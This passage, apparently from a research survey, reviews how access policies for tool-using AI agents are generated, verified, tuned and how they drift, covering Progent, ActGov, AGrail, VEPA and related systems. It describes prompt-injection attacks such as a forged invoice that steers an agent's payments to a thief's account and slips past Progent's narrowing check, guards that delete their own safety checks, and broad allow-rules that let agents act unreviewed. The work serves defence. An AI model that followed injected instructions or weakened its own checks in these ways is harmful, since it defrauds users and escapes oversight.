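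These systems are hard to compare because researchers have no agreed way to evaluate them, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). The paper recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### A rule that is slightly too wide

Written requirements can cover many tasks at once, but a small slip in translating them can expose a lot. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, give the example of a requirement to let developers read project files:

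```
intended:   allow read if user is a developer and path matches "project-data/*"
generated:  allow read if user is a developer and path matches "project-*"
```

The asterisk stands for any text. Suppose the company has other folders whose names begin with "project-":

| File | Intended rule | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|
| project-data/plan.txt | Allowed | Allowed |
| project-payroll/salaries.csv | Denied | Allowed |
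| project-keys/server.pem | Denied | Allowed |
| project-merger/offer.docx, created next year | Denied | Allowed |

Developers would not notice the error, because every file they need opens. A test that reads a file in project-data passes under both rules. Trying to read the payroll file would expose the error, but somebody has to think to test that.

Asking a language model to review the rule is not reliable either. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers showed models real cloud policies and asked whether each policy would allow particular requests. The reasoning models were right 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though their explanations of the policies were fluent and consistent.

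An exact comparison does find the error. A solver searches for any request that the generated rule allows but the intended rule denies. Here it might return a developer's request to read project-payroll/salaries.csv. If no such request exists, the solver can prove it, which no list of test cases can do.

The comparison requires a formal version of the intended rule. If there isn't one, a person can instead review a precise summary of what the policy allows. A tool called PolicySummarizer calculates a pattern that covers all the allowed requests, and a language model then simplifies it. If the simplified pattern differs too much from the original, the tool shows the original. On the hardest task in a user study, PolicySummarizer raised people's accuracy at reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

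### Building the target before the policy

AutoCedar creates the formal version of the requirements first and then writes a policy to match. It uses Cedar, a language for access policies that software can translate into logic and compare exactly. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe the method:

1. A language model proposes a vocabulary, such as the types of user and the properties of each file. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves each item.
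2. The model works out which actions each sentence of the requirements concerns. If the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.
3. The model translates each sentence into a small condition. The reviewer compares a plain-English version with the original sentence and approves or rejects it.
4. Software combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A floor is access that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a limit that it must not exceed.
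5. The model writes a complete policy, and a verifier checks it against every floor and ceiling.
6. If a check fails, the model receives a repair message that tells it to tighten or loosen the policy, with an example request where available. It gets up to 20 attempts by default, and the target stays fixed throughout.

With "project-data/*" as the ceiling, the rule for "project-*" would fail step 5. The repair message would tell the model to tighten the rule and could include the payroll file as an example. But if the reviewer had approved "project-*" in step 3, the verifier would accept the rule.

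The vocabulary can cause similar errors. Vatsa and colleagues describe a musician who wants her band to be able to download an unreleased album. If the vocabulary records only the role "band member" and not which band, members of any band can download it, and no later check can detect the mistake. Similarly, the office's payment rule needs a field for each supplier's account on file, because without it no policy can compare the two account numbers.

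Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements with reference policies that a separate program had compiled. The language model GPT-6-Luna wrote policies both with AutoCedar and without it. Its policies were equivalent to the reference in 178 cases with AutoCedar and 132 without it.

AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 cases, and all 197 policies passed their own checks. Nineteen of them, about one in ten, still differed from the reference because their targets were wrong. Sixteen of the 19 granted too much access because a floor required access that the reference denied, and one more had both this error and a ceiling that was too strict.

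The evaluation also used 316 access requests based on real requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar decided 268 correctly, compared with 109 for direct generation. Most of AutoCedar's failures were requests that its vocabulary couldn't express.

The 200 test requirements were clearer than most real documents, because a model had written them from structured specifications. Vatsa and colleagues have also not yet evaluated AutoCedar with people approving the conditions. A careful person could help most at step 3, though someone with hundreds of conditions to approve might become careless. AutoCedar records the sentence each condition came from, which should also help when the requirements change.

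### Training a model on the verifier's feedback

AutoCedar needs a verifier and several model calls for every policy. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) tried to train small models to write a correct policy on the first attempt.

One of their requirements allows finance managers to issue payments only during business hours and only for approved invoices. Requests from the corporate network don't need the approval, but the time limit still applies. If the exception is written as a separate rule, managers on the network can also issue payments at midnight. The policy is still valid Cedar, and the mistake is easy to miss.

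Training had two stages:

1. The model learned to reproduce 4,386 policies that had passed verification.
2. The model wrote eight policies for each of about a thousand new requirements, and training favoured those that passed. If all eight failed, a simple pass-or-fail score taught the model nothing. This happened in 39% of groups for the smaller model. The most successful version, RAISE-OC, then added a failed check to the prompt, with an example request where available, and let the model try again. A correction to the training step helped the model learn to succeed without these hints.

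Zhou and colleagues tested the models on 375 requirements that they had kept out of training:

| Model | Correct policies |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, not trained on the task | 30.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, not trained on the task | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after the first stage | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after both stages of RAISE-OC | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after the first stage, then repairing failures with the verifier's messages | 64.0% |

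Most of the improvement came from the first stage. RAISE-OC added four percentage points, and the five other second-stage methods each added less than one. Showing the model the verifier's messages while it was writing added 21 points, so a company that has a verifier should use it on every policy, even with a trained model. More than half of the trained model's first attempts were still wrong, but 99% of all its first attempts were valid Cedar, so most of the faulty policies would load normally.

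In another test, Zhou and colleagues used a different second-stage method and trained the model on 1,024 cases from one invented organisation, with a fixed vocabulary and six possible actions. The share of correct policies on new combinations of rules rose from 7.8% to 94.9%. A company whose vocabulary rarely changes might get similar results, but it would first need about a thousand verified examples.

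AutoCedar produced the targets for both the training data and the main test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their models may partly have learned AutoCedar's interpretations of ambiguous requirements. This could also have helped the trained models in the comparison with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each training method was run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Policies from past behaviour

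Policy mining derives rules from what agents have done before. Software groups past traces by task or role, lists the tools and values that appear in each group, and permits them in future sessions. For the office agent, it might allow payments only to accounts the office has paid before, which would stop the forged Northgate invoice but also block the first payment to every new supplier.

**Rare needs are missing from the log.** If a need arises in one session in 1,000, a log of 1,000 independent sessions has a 37% chance of not containing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 sessions. Seasonal work is harder to capture because a log from September to November contains no year-end accounts, however many sessions it covers. This error shows up when the policy blocks the agent from doing the work.

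**The mined policy also permits unnecessary past access.** Suppose the agent opened the payroll folder whenever it prepared a sales report, although it never needed to. The policy will allow access to that folder. Replaying the old traces can't reveal the error, because the policy allows everything in them. Leaving out infrequent actions would remove some of the unnecessary access, but it would also block more of the actions the agent rarely needs.

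Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM* that frequent use of a tool doesn't prove that a task needs it. A new agent also has no history to mine. *Pincer* (2026) describes a system that attaches lists of accessed files to past requests, so that a model can infer what similar requests need. Because an attacker may have influenced these lists, the system treats them as untrusted unless the user explicitly authorised each access.

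PRISM tests necessity by experiment. It runs a task in a sandbox with and without a tool and compares the results:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

The effect of removing a tool depends on which other tools are available. If two tools can do the same job, the task still succeeds without either one but fails without both. Testing every combination would take too long, so PRISM trains a model on 512 sandbox runs per benchmark and uses it to predict the results for the remaining combinations. PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a limited set of tools.

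Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks with 160 tools. It reduced the number of tools per role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of the tasks. The share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from one compromised tool fell from 100% to 15.9%.

These experiments can remove past excess access, but they cover only the tasks someone thought to include, so the rules may still omit access that is rarely needed. PRISM also chooses tools without restricting their arguments, so an agent that pays invoices would keep its payment tool and could still pay the wrong account.

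### Rules written by people

People who write their own rules don't necessarily get better protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action, and another decided only on actions a model had flagged. The third group set rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

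| Method | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model review, with a person deciding on flagged actions | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the user's own rules showed a statistically reliable difference from approving every action, but not from model review.

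Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, deferring most decisions. They then approved 133 of the 199 out-of-task actions the agent asked about. Only 15 such actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The model had flagged all seven out-of-task actions, so the failures in that group also came from human approvals.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since the seven actions included buying $12 travel insurance and phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted the actions as overreach because the task didn't call for them, whether or not they would have harmed the user. The study didn't test model-written rules, so it doesn't show whether people or models write better ones.

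Even a "never" rule works only if software recognises which tools the rule covers. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted tools by their likely consequences. With a "never" rule for each type of action, this setup failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered.

Developers often write their rules in a form that no software enforces. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which contain plain-language instructions for Claude Code. Only 4% to 16% of the security rules in these files had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly the control had to match. A developer can turn "never run npm publish" into a deny rule that blocks the command, but can't do the same for "never put customer secrets in logs", because the built-in controls don't inspect what goes into a log.

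These percentages don't show how many projects are unprotected, because teams may use their own scripts or other checks that the study didn't count. The study's method of finding rules also missed about a third of them. But a developer who writes such a rule isn't told whether anything will enforce it. Yan suggests that Claude Code and similar products could show this beside each rule. A policy generator could do the same by listing the instructions it couldn't turn into rules.

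## Updating access rules without loosening them by accident

An office keeps adding suppliers, tools and kinds of work, so the policy for its agents needs regular changes. A policy tuner can make these changes automatically, but it learns much more about the work it blocks than about the harm it lets through, so without a safeguard it will tend to loosen the rules.

### What the tuner tries to minimise

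For a policy π, let *H*(π) be the expected monthly loss from harmful actions that the policy allows, and *W*(π) the expected monthly cost of harmless work that it blocks or delays. The best policy minimises the total:

*J*(π) = *H*(π) + *W*(π)

The office can measure *W* every day because each block leaves a log entry, and the blocked user usually retries, complains or asks for an exception. *H* is much harder to measure because a harmful action that the policy allowed looks like any other successful call. The office may learn of a forged payment only when the real supplier asks for its money. If the office discovers a share *d* of its losses before the next update, the tuner in effect minimises *dH*(π) + *W*(π).

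Suppose staff review 400 first payments to new suppliers each month, at a cost of €2 each. On average, one of these payments is a forgery for €1,840, and the reviewers catch it. An allow-rule that ended the reviews would save €800 but lose €1,840, a net loss of €1,040 a month. But if the office discovers only one in five forged payments before the next update, the tuner counts an average monthly loss of only €368 and calculates that the rule saves €432. It would reject the rule only if the office discovered more than about 43% of the losses.

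If *d* is close to zero, a policy that allows everything scores best by the tuner's figures. A better optimiser would only reach that policy faster. The tuner therefore needs constraints that don't depend on its estimate of harm, such as fixed safety conditions or a ban on widening access without approval.

### Treating tightening and loosening differently

Software can be allowed to tighten rules immediately, but it should need approval or independent evidence to loosen them, because a mistaken loosening is much harder to notice than a mistaken tightening.

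Automatic tightening can also cause harm. Blocking the payroll run on the last day of the month could do more damage than most frauds. Rules that tighten easily and loosen slowly may also accumulate until the agent can do very little, and frustrated users then approve every request or switch the protection off. The approach works best where a blocked agent can ask a person and continue working.

It also requires a reliable way to tell the two kinds of change apart, which is harder than it seems. Suppose a tuner changes "forbid payments above €5,000" to "forbid payments above €5,000 to new suppliers". The new rule is longer and more specific, but it allows more because it no longer forbids these payments to anyone else.

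### How Progent detects a wider policy

Progent makes this distinction with the same kind of solver comparison that can expose a generated rule wider than the intended one. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, express permissions as symbolic rules about tool names and arguments. For the office, a rule might be:

```
allow send_payment when account == "4471" and amount < 5000
```

Progent allows a call if at least one allow-rule matches it and no forbid-rule does. It blocks everything else by default. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. For each update, the solver searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't:

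∃ call: new(call) ∧ ¬old(call)

If no such call exists, the update is a narrowing, and Progent applies it immediately. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. These are the results for three changes to the rule above:

| Proposed change | Newly allowed call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit to €2,000 | None | Applied immediately |
| Also allow account 9026 | €100 to 9026 | Needs approval |
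| Lower the limit to €2,000 and replace 4471 with 9026 | €100 to 9026 | Needs approval |

The third change removes far more access than it adds, but allowing even one new call requires approval. An injection may cause the language model to propose this change, but it can't make the solver classify the change as a narrowing.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

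| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had read any hostile text. The 1.0% result represents a user who approves every expansion, so it doesn't test the approval step. The 0% result assumes a careful reviewer who never allows unrestricted payments and rejects any attempt to add an attacker's address. Real users probably fall between the two, since they often approve prompts by habit.

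Only 6% of updates expanded access, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the updating process, such as hidden instructions for the model to allow all tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

The guarantee is relative to the first policy, which Progent, like Conseca, would have to write without knowing Northgate's account number. That policy might therefore allow payments to any account. If the agent then reads the forged invoice, the model could propose limiting payments to the thief's account, 9026. The solver would correctly classify this as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without asking anyone, so the agent could then pay only that account.

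Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because an attacker who controls the information could mislead a person in the same way.

Progent's task-specific policies also last only one task. A permanent allow-rule would affect every later session, so a mistaken approval would do much more harm. The same solver comparison would work for permanent rules, but these tests don't show how well people would review them over months of updates.

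### How ActGov checks a policy before release

ActGov produces a policy that stays in force across tasks. Its solver checks the policy against fixed safety conditions instead of comparing it with the previous version. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe this process:

1. Developers define a fixed list of attributes for every tool call, such as whether it sends something outside the company and where each argument came from.
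2. A language model proposes rules based on these attributes. It works from the tools' specifications, traces of harmless tasks and records of failures. Harmless tasks that the policy blocked point to rules that are too strict, and successful attacks point to missing ones.
3. The solver Z3 searches for a combination of attributes that the policy allows but a safety condition forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules.
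4. An administrator reviews the finished policy.
5. The developers freeze the policy. While the agent runs, software fills in the attributes for each call and applies the rules, with no further solving.

The instructions for step 2 also apply a version of the asymmetry by letting evidence from attacks justify new restrictions but never new permissions. As long as the model follows this instruction, an attacker's text can't become a reason to loosen the policy.

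The solver's query in step 3 is:

∃ *r*, *v*: Domain(*r*) ∧ Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Safe(*r*, *v*)

Here *r* is a combination of attribute values and *v* is a decision, either "allow" or "deny". The query checks whether the policy's decision breaks a safety condition for at least one possible combination.

A toy policy for the office needs three yes-or-no attributes:

- *s*: the action sends money or data out of the company
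- *a*: the user's task authorises sending
- *u*: the recipient came from untrusted text

The safety condition is that the policy must deny any action for which both *s* and *u* are true. Suppose the model's first draft has a single rule, which denies sending unless the task authorises it. The draft allows an action when ¬*s* ∨ *a* is true, so the solver looks for values that satisfy

(¬*s* ∨ *a*) ∧ *s* ∧ *u*

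There is exactly one solution, in which all three attributes are true. This is the forged Northgate invoice: the user asked for a payment, but the account number came from an email. The model then adds a second rule that denies the action if *s* and *u* are both true. The query becomes

(¬*s* ∨ *a*) ∧ ¬(*s* ∧ *u*) ∧ *s* ∧ *u*

This contradicts itself, so no solution exists and the policy passes. The table lists the decisions for actions that send something out. Actions that send nothing can't break the condition.

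| Task authorises sending (*a*) | Recipient from untrusted text (*u*) | First draft | With the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Deny | Deny |
| No | Yes | Deny | Deny |
| Yes | No | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | Yes | **Allow** | Deny |

The second rule also blocks legitimate payments to a new supplier whose account number appears only on its invoice. The solver doesn't detect this problem because the safety condition covers only harm.

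A person could check this toy policy by hand, but ActGov's published catalogue has more than 60 attributes, far too many to list every combination.

### What ActGov achieved in tests

In the main test, GPT-5.5 proposed the rules over ten rounds, with human review. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the four agent models. AgentDyn is the harder benchmark because its tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties.

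| | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| ActGov, with rules made for the other benchmark | 10.0% | 0% | 22.4% | 0% |

On AgentDyn, ActGov reduced successful attacks from 24 to 2 out of 280, but it also prevented the agent from completing about a fifth of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have finished. With the other three models, the completion rate for harmless tasks on AgentDyn fell less, by 0 to 3.4 percentage points.

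The comparison with Progent is uneven because ActGov's rules were refined over ten rounds on the same benchmark, whereas Progent wrote a policy for each task as it arrived. Progent also completed more harmless AgentDojo tasks than ActGov with this model, though fewer with the other three models.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to a company whose work changes. On unfamiliar tasks, the frozen policy blocked every attack but also nearly all of the useful work, leaving a completion rate of 10%. Zhang and colleagues present this as a deliberate preference for safety, but most offices would quickly have to loosen such a policy.

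Even the main AgentDyn results may be too favourable. Zhang and colleagues split the benchmark by pairs of user task and attack, so the same user task can appear both in the half used to write the rules and in the half used to test them. The AgentDyn completion rates match fractions with a denominator of 60, the total number of user tasks. This suggests that the test included every user task and that the rule writer had already worked with many of them.

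The choice of model to write the rules also mattered. In tests with no human review, less data and fewer rounds, the agent completed 53.3% of harmless AgentDyn tasks under DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rules, but only about 30% under rules from two other models. The attack success rate stayed below 1% in every case, so a weak rule writer mainly made the agent less useful.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers combinations of attributes, so its guarantee holds only if the software fills in the attributes correctly. A language model helps decide where each argument came from and what role it plays. If it wrongly labels the account on the forged invoice as trusted, *u* becomes false and the policy allows the payment. In the published catalogue, 8 of the 19 rules directly use at least one attribute that a language model helps to fill in, so a wrong label can defeat any of these rules even though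 the proof is correct.

The safety conditions may also be incomplete. The toy condition covers the recipient but not the amount, so an email that changed €1,840 to €18,400 would pass if the account number was right. Several of ActGov's real rules are very specific, such as one that stops an agent from reading a bank balance before paying a bill unless the task requires it. Such rules help against known attacks, but a new tool will need conditions that nobody has written yet.

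ActGov's query also misses updates that widen access in areas the safety conditions don't cover, so the solver accepts them. Progent's comparison finds every widening but can't determine whether it is dangerous. A company could use both checks, rejecting updates that break a safety condition and sending all other widenings to a person for review.

### Guards that learn from their own decisions

Some guards update their own safety checks as they work. An early example is *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which stores checks in a memory and retrieves them when the agent attempts a similar action. For example, before an agent moves a file, AGrail might check whether this would overwrite an existing file. AGrail uses two copies of a language model. One retrieves the stored checks and revises them or adds new ones. The other carries out the checks and deletes any it classifies as redundant,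 wrong or likely to block legitimate work.

AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped every prompt injection in a test on a simulated operating system but also blocked 4.4% of harmless actions. In a separate test of rules for web agents, its accuracy was 95.6% with no memory, 96.5% with a frozen memory and 99.1% with a memory that kept updating. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini, benefited more from updating, but its accuracy varied by about eight percentage points with the order of the cases.

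AGrail's weakness as a policy tuner is that the model can delete a safety check without approval or outside evidence. Luo and colleagues call AGrail a "lifelong" guardrail, but they tested how its memory develops by repeating a single action. The memory settled after about four rounds, which shows that the process can converge, but not that it stays reliable over thousands of different actions.

Later systems require more evidence. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that turns users' reports of mistakes into general guidelines. The guard uses a guideline only after enough cases have supported it, and developers can set a stricter threshold for guidelines that allow actions than for those that refuse them. Across three benchmarks, LiSA raised the average F1 score from 0.818 to 0.962, compared with 0.857 for AGrail. When the experimenters reversed 20% of the reports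 at random, LiSA scored 0.917 with the evidence threshold and 0.854 without it.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar threshold to executable rules. A language model proposes changes to fix recent mistakes, and ordinary code rejects any policy whose rules contradict each other. The system also measures how many previously correct decisions each proposal would reverse. It scores each proposal on fixing mistakes and on preserving correct decisions, then chooses the one whose lower score is highest.

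A new rule takes effect only when the estimated median of its error rate is 5% or less. That requires 13 supporting cases if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. In a 20-round test that mixed three benchmarks, VEPA had an F1 score of about 0.87, compared with 0.83 for LiSA and 0.79 for AGrail. In a separate ten-round test, removing the check for contradictions and invalid rules lowered the score by 0.13, while removing the evidence threshold lowered it by only 0.03.

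The default threshold would be far too loose for the office. The allow-rule for first payments is wrong once in 400 cases, or 0.25%, well within a 5% limit. But ending the reviews saves money only if fewer than about 0.11% of payments are forged. By the same formula, the office would need about 2,750 supporting cases with no contradictions to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.11%. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers can set a stricter threshold for allow-rules, although their experiments used the same threshold for both kinds of rule.

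These tests also leave out the main reason tuners loosen rules, which is that most reports in a real office would be about blocked work. In LiSA's simulation, the guard received a report on every case it got wrong. In VEPA's standard setting, it received the right answer for a random half of all cases. The feedback was therefore as likely to reveal a missed attack as wrongly blocked work, and neither result shows how the guard would perform with more one-sided reports.

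There is little evidence from long-term use. VEPA's longest test ran for 30 rounds on recorded sessions. The security company Sangfor has used a self-updating guard in its product since April 2026, but it screens chat messages, not tool calls. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guard handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff having to take over. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process.

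Sangfor's staff still confirm each new threat before retraining begins. To keep false alarms low, the training data include harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Two months is long enough to show that the process works in practice, but not to rule out gradual drift.

Other designs change what the system stores. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns lessons into executable checking tools that undergo independent audits. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) updates both the guard and the safety software around the agent, at different speeds.

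### A procedure for updates

Suppose the tuner proposes the allow-rule for first payments under €2,000, and a solver confirms that the rule widens access. A company can limit the damage from a mistake by releasing the rule in steps, much as it would new software.

To replay past traffic, software applies the old and new policies to recorded tool calls and lists every decision that changes. VEPA takes about 0.25 milliseconds to check one call against a rule, so a million recorded calls would take about four minutes. Replay is good at finding work that a tighter rule would block, but worse at finding harm from a looser rule, because the log contains few attacks and most are unlabeled. The log also doesn't record what an agent would have done next if the old policy had not blocked it, so the company should add simulated attacks to the replay.

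The company can **run the new policy in shadow**, where it makes decisions on live traffic but the old policy stays in control. For the payment rule, staff keep reviewing first payments, and the company counts how often they reject one that the new rule would have allowed. This gives the tuner direct evidence of harm without adding risk. The drawback is time, since 2,750 cases take about seven months at 400 payments a month. The office should expect about seven forgeries in that period, enough to reject the rule. The count also depends on the reviewers' accuracy, because a forgery they approve by habit counts as support for the rule.

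**The company can release the new rule to a few agents first.** If 5% of agents use it, the company risks about 5% of the loss it would face from a full release. A small release also shows things a shadow run can't, such as what agents do once they have the new permission. But it provides little evidence about rare attacks. If the company receives one forged invoice a month, these agents would receive one every 20 months on average, so a trial without incidents is not evidence that the rule is safe. Small releases are more informative for tighter rules, because blocked work shows up within days.

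**New permissions could expire.** Each widening could end after 90 days unless someone renews it, so permissions nobody needs would disappear without anyone having to notice them. This would create more work and some badly timed blocks. A company with 200 such permissions would face about 800 renewals a year, and people may approve them without looking. A permission for year-end accounts would expire long before the next December. Automatically renewing any permission in use would save effort but defeat the purpose, because a thief's payments would also count as use.

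The company should store every version of the policy, with the reason for each change, so that it can restore an earlier one within minutes. A rollback limits further losses, but it can't recover payments that have already gone out. Undoing a change that tightened the policy can also reopen a security hole, so it needs the same approval as any other loosening.

The company also has to decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. VEPA automatically withdraws a rule when contradicting evidence pushes the rule's estimated error rate above the limit. With the default settings, it would withdraw a rule with 100 supporting cases only at the fifth contradiction. That may be reasonable for a rule about reading calendars, but one confirmed forgery should be enough to suspend a rule about payments until someone has investigated.

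## How adaptive policies drift from what was intended

Drift rarely gives as clear a signal as a confirmed forgery, because each contributing change seemed reasonable at the time. An attacker can cause drift on purpose, but it also has four ordinary causes: permissions accumulate, tuners learn from careless approvals, blocked actions leave no outcome to learn from, and normal work changes.

### Permissions accumulate

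Adding a permission immediately ends an annoying interruption, while removing one has no immediate benefit. Some products make adding permissions very easy. According to the security company UpGuard (2026), Claude Code offers to add an allow-rule when it keeps repeating similar actions. The rule has to cover slightly different versions of the action, so it may allow a command with any arguments. Someone who is tired of approving one Python script may end up with a rule that allows every command beginning with "python". The agent can then write a program that deletes files or uploads passwords, and run it without review.

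Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar programs, which are nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of users with rules, so either about 48% or about 24% of users had given the agent almost unrestricted access. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

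Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

UpGuard counted the permissions in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. In 22.2% of the files, a rule let the agent delete files without asking, and 29.0% allowed any use of "find", a search command that can also run other programs. Only 1.1% contained a deny rule. Most developers keep these files private, so the sample may not be typical.

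Old permissions also tend to stay in place. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for coding agents and found that 58% had never changed since they were created, compared with 14% of files that control automated builds and tests. This evidence is indirect, because few of the agent files declared permissions and many may have been new. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire.

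*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes 44 incidents in which a permission given for one purpose came to cover others. In 28 of them, agents carried their authority into later tasks. In most of the other 16, agents disclosed material that the original permission didn't cover.

This kind of drift shows up as a growing list of permissions, many of which no agent has used for months.

### Approvals are weak evidence

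Suppose a policy tuner adds an allow-rule for a type of command after three approvals, and permanently rejects the type after one refusal. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If the three decisions were independent, the tuner would allow a dangerous type with probability 0.864³, or about 64%. Late in long sessions, testers approved about 95%, which would raise the probability to about 86%.

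It is doubtful that the three decisions are independent, because the same person may make them all with the same habits. If that person always decides the same way, the second and third approvals add no information. The table shows both cases and includes two groups from Yan's user study, whose participants faced milder actions that went beyond the assigned task.

| Reviewers | Bad actions approved | Admitted if decisions are independent | Admitted if decisions never vary |
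|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, whole study | 86.4% | 64% | 86% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 40% | 7% | 40% |
| Yan's participants, asked under their own rules | 67% | 30% | 67% |

Reviewers might also grow more suspicious each time a command returns. Even then, at an approval rate of 86.4%, the chance that all three reviews approve it can't fall below 59%, because the chance of at least one refusal is at most 3 × 13.6%, or about 41%.

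If a refusal only resets the tuner's count of approvals to zero, a dangerous command has a 99% chance of getting three approvals in a row within ten requests, assuming each decision is independent.

The tuner will usually be right because most command types are harmless, but the approvals add little to its accuracy. Suppose one type in 100 is dangerous and reviewers approve 97% of harmless commands, which is roughly the overall approval rate in Claude Code. Three independent approvals lower the chance that a type is dangerous only from 1% to 0.7%. Requiring more approvals helps slowly. It would take 21 to reduce a dangerous type's chance of being admitted to 5%, and no number is enough if reviewers always make the same decision about a given type.

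A careful approval in one case may not justify a general rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people accept a permission in one task or environment and refuse it in another. An accountant might approve first payments to three suppliers because she phoned each one beforehand. If the log records only her approvals, the tuner will infer that first payments are safe and create a rule that allows them without the phone calls that made them safe. Many approvals are less careful than hers. Only 47.7% of the study's survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully.

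Signs of this problem include approvals that take a second or two, and refusals that become rarer as a session goes on. A company can measure it directly by occasionally showing reviewers a dangerous request that the software will never run, as in Anthropic's study.

### Blocked actions leave no outcome

If a gate blocks a payment, nobody learns whether the money would have gone to a thief. This is the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

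In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When a model rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, D'Amour could check whether the applicant repaid. He couldn't do this for applicants the model approved but the officer had rejected, because they never received a loan.

An office that wants to loosen its policy doesn't know whether the payments it blocked were genuine. Suppose it blocked 30 of 1,000 first payments, and two of the 970 that went through turned out to be forged. A new policy would release 20 of the blocked payments. If all 20 were genuine, the new policy would let through two forgeries among 990 payments, or 0.2%. If all 20 were forged, it would let through 22, or 2.2%. The payment log can't narrow this range. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial of two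 live policies, one stricter than the other, can do so. A tighter policy doesn't have this problem, because the office already knows what happened to every payment the new rules would stop.

Missing outcomes can also keep a policy too strict. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies models that learn outcomes only for the cases they accept. Suppose a tenth of all cases belong to a group that has nothing in common with the rest, and these cases only just deserve acceptance. If the first few examples happen to look bad, the model rejects the whole group. It then sees no more outcomes from that group, so it may never correct the mistake.

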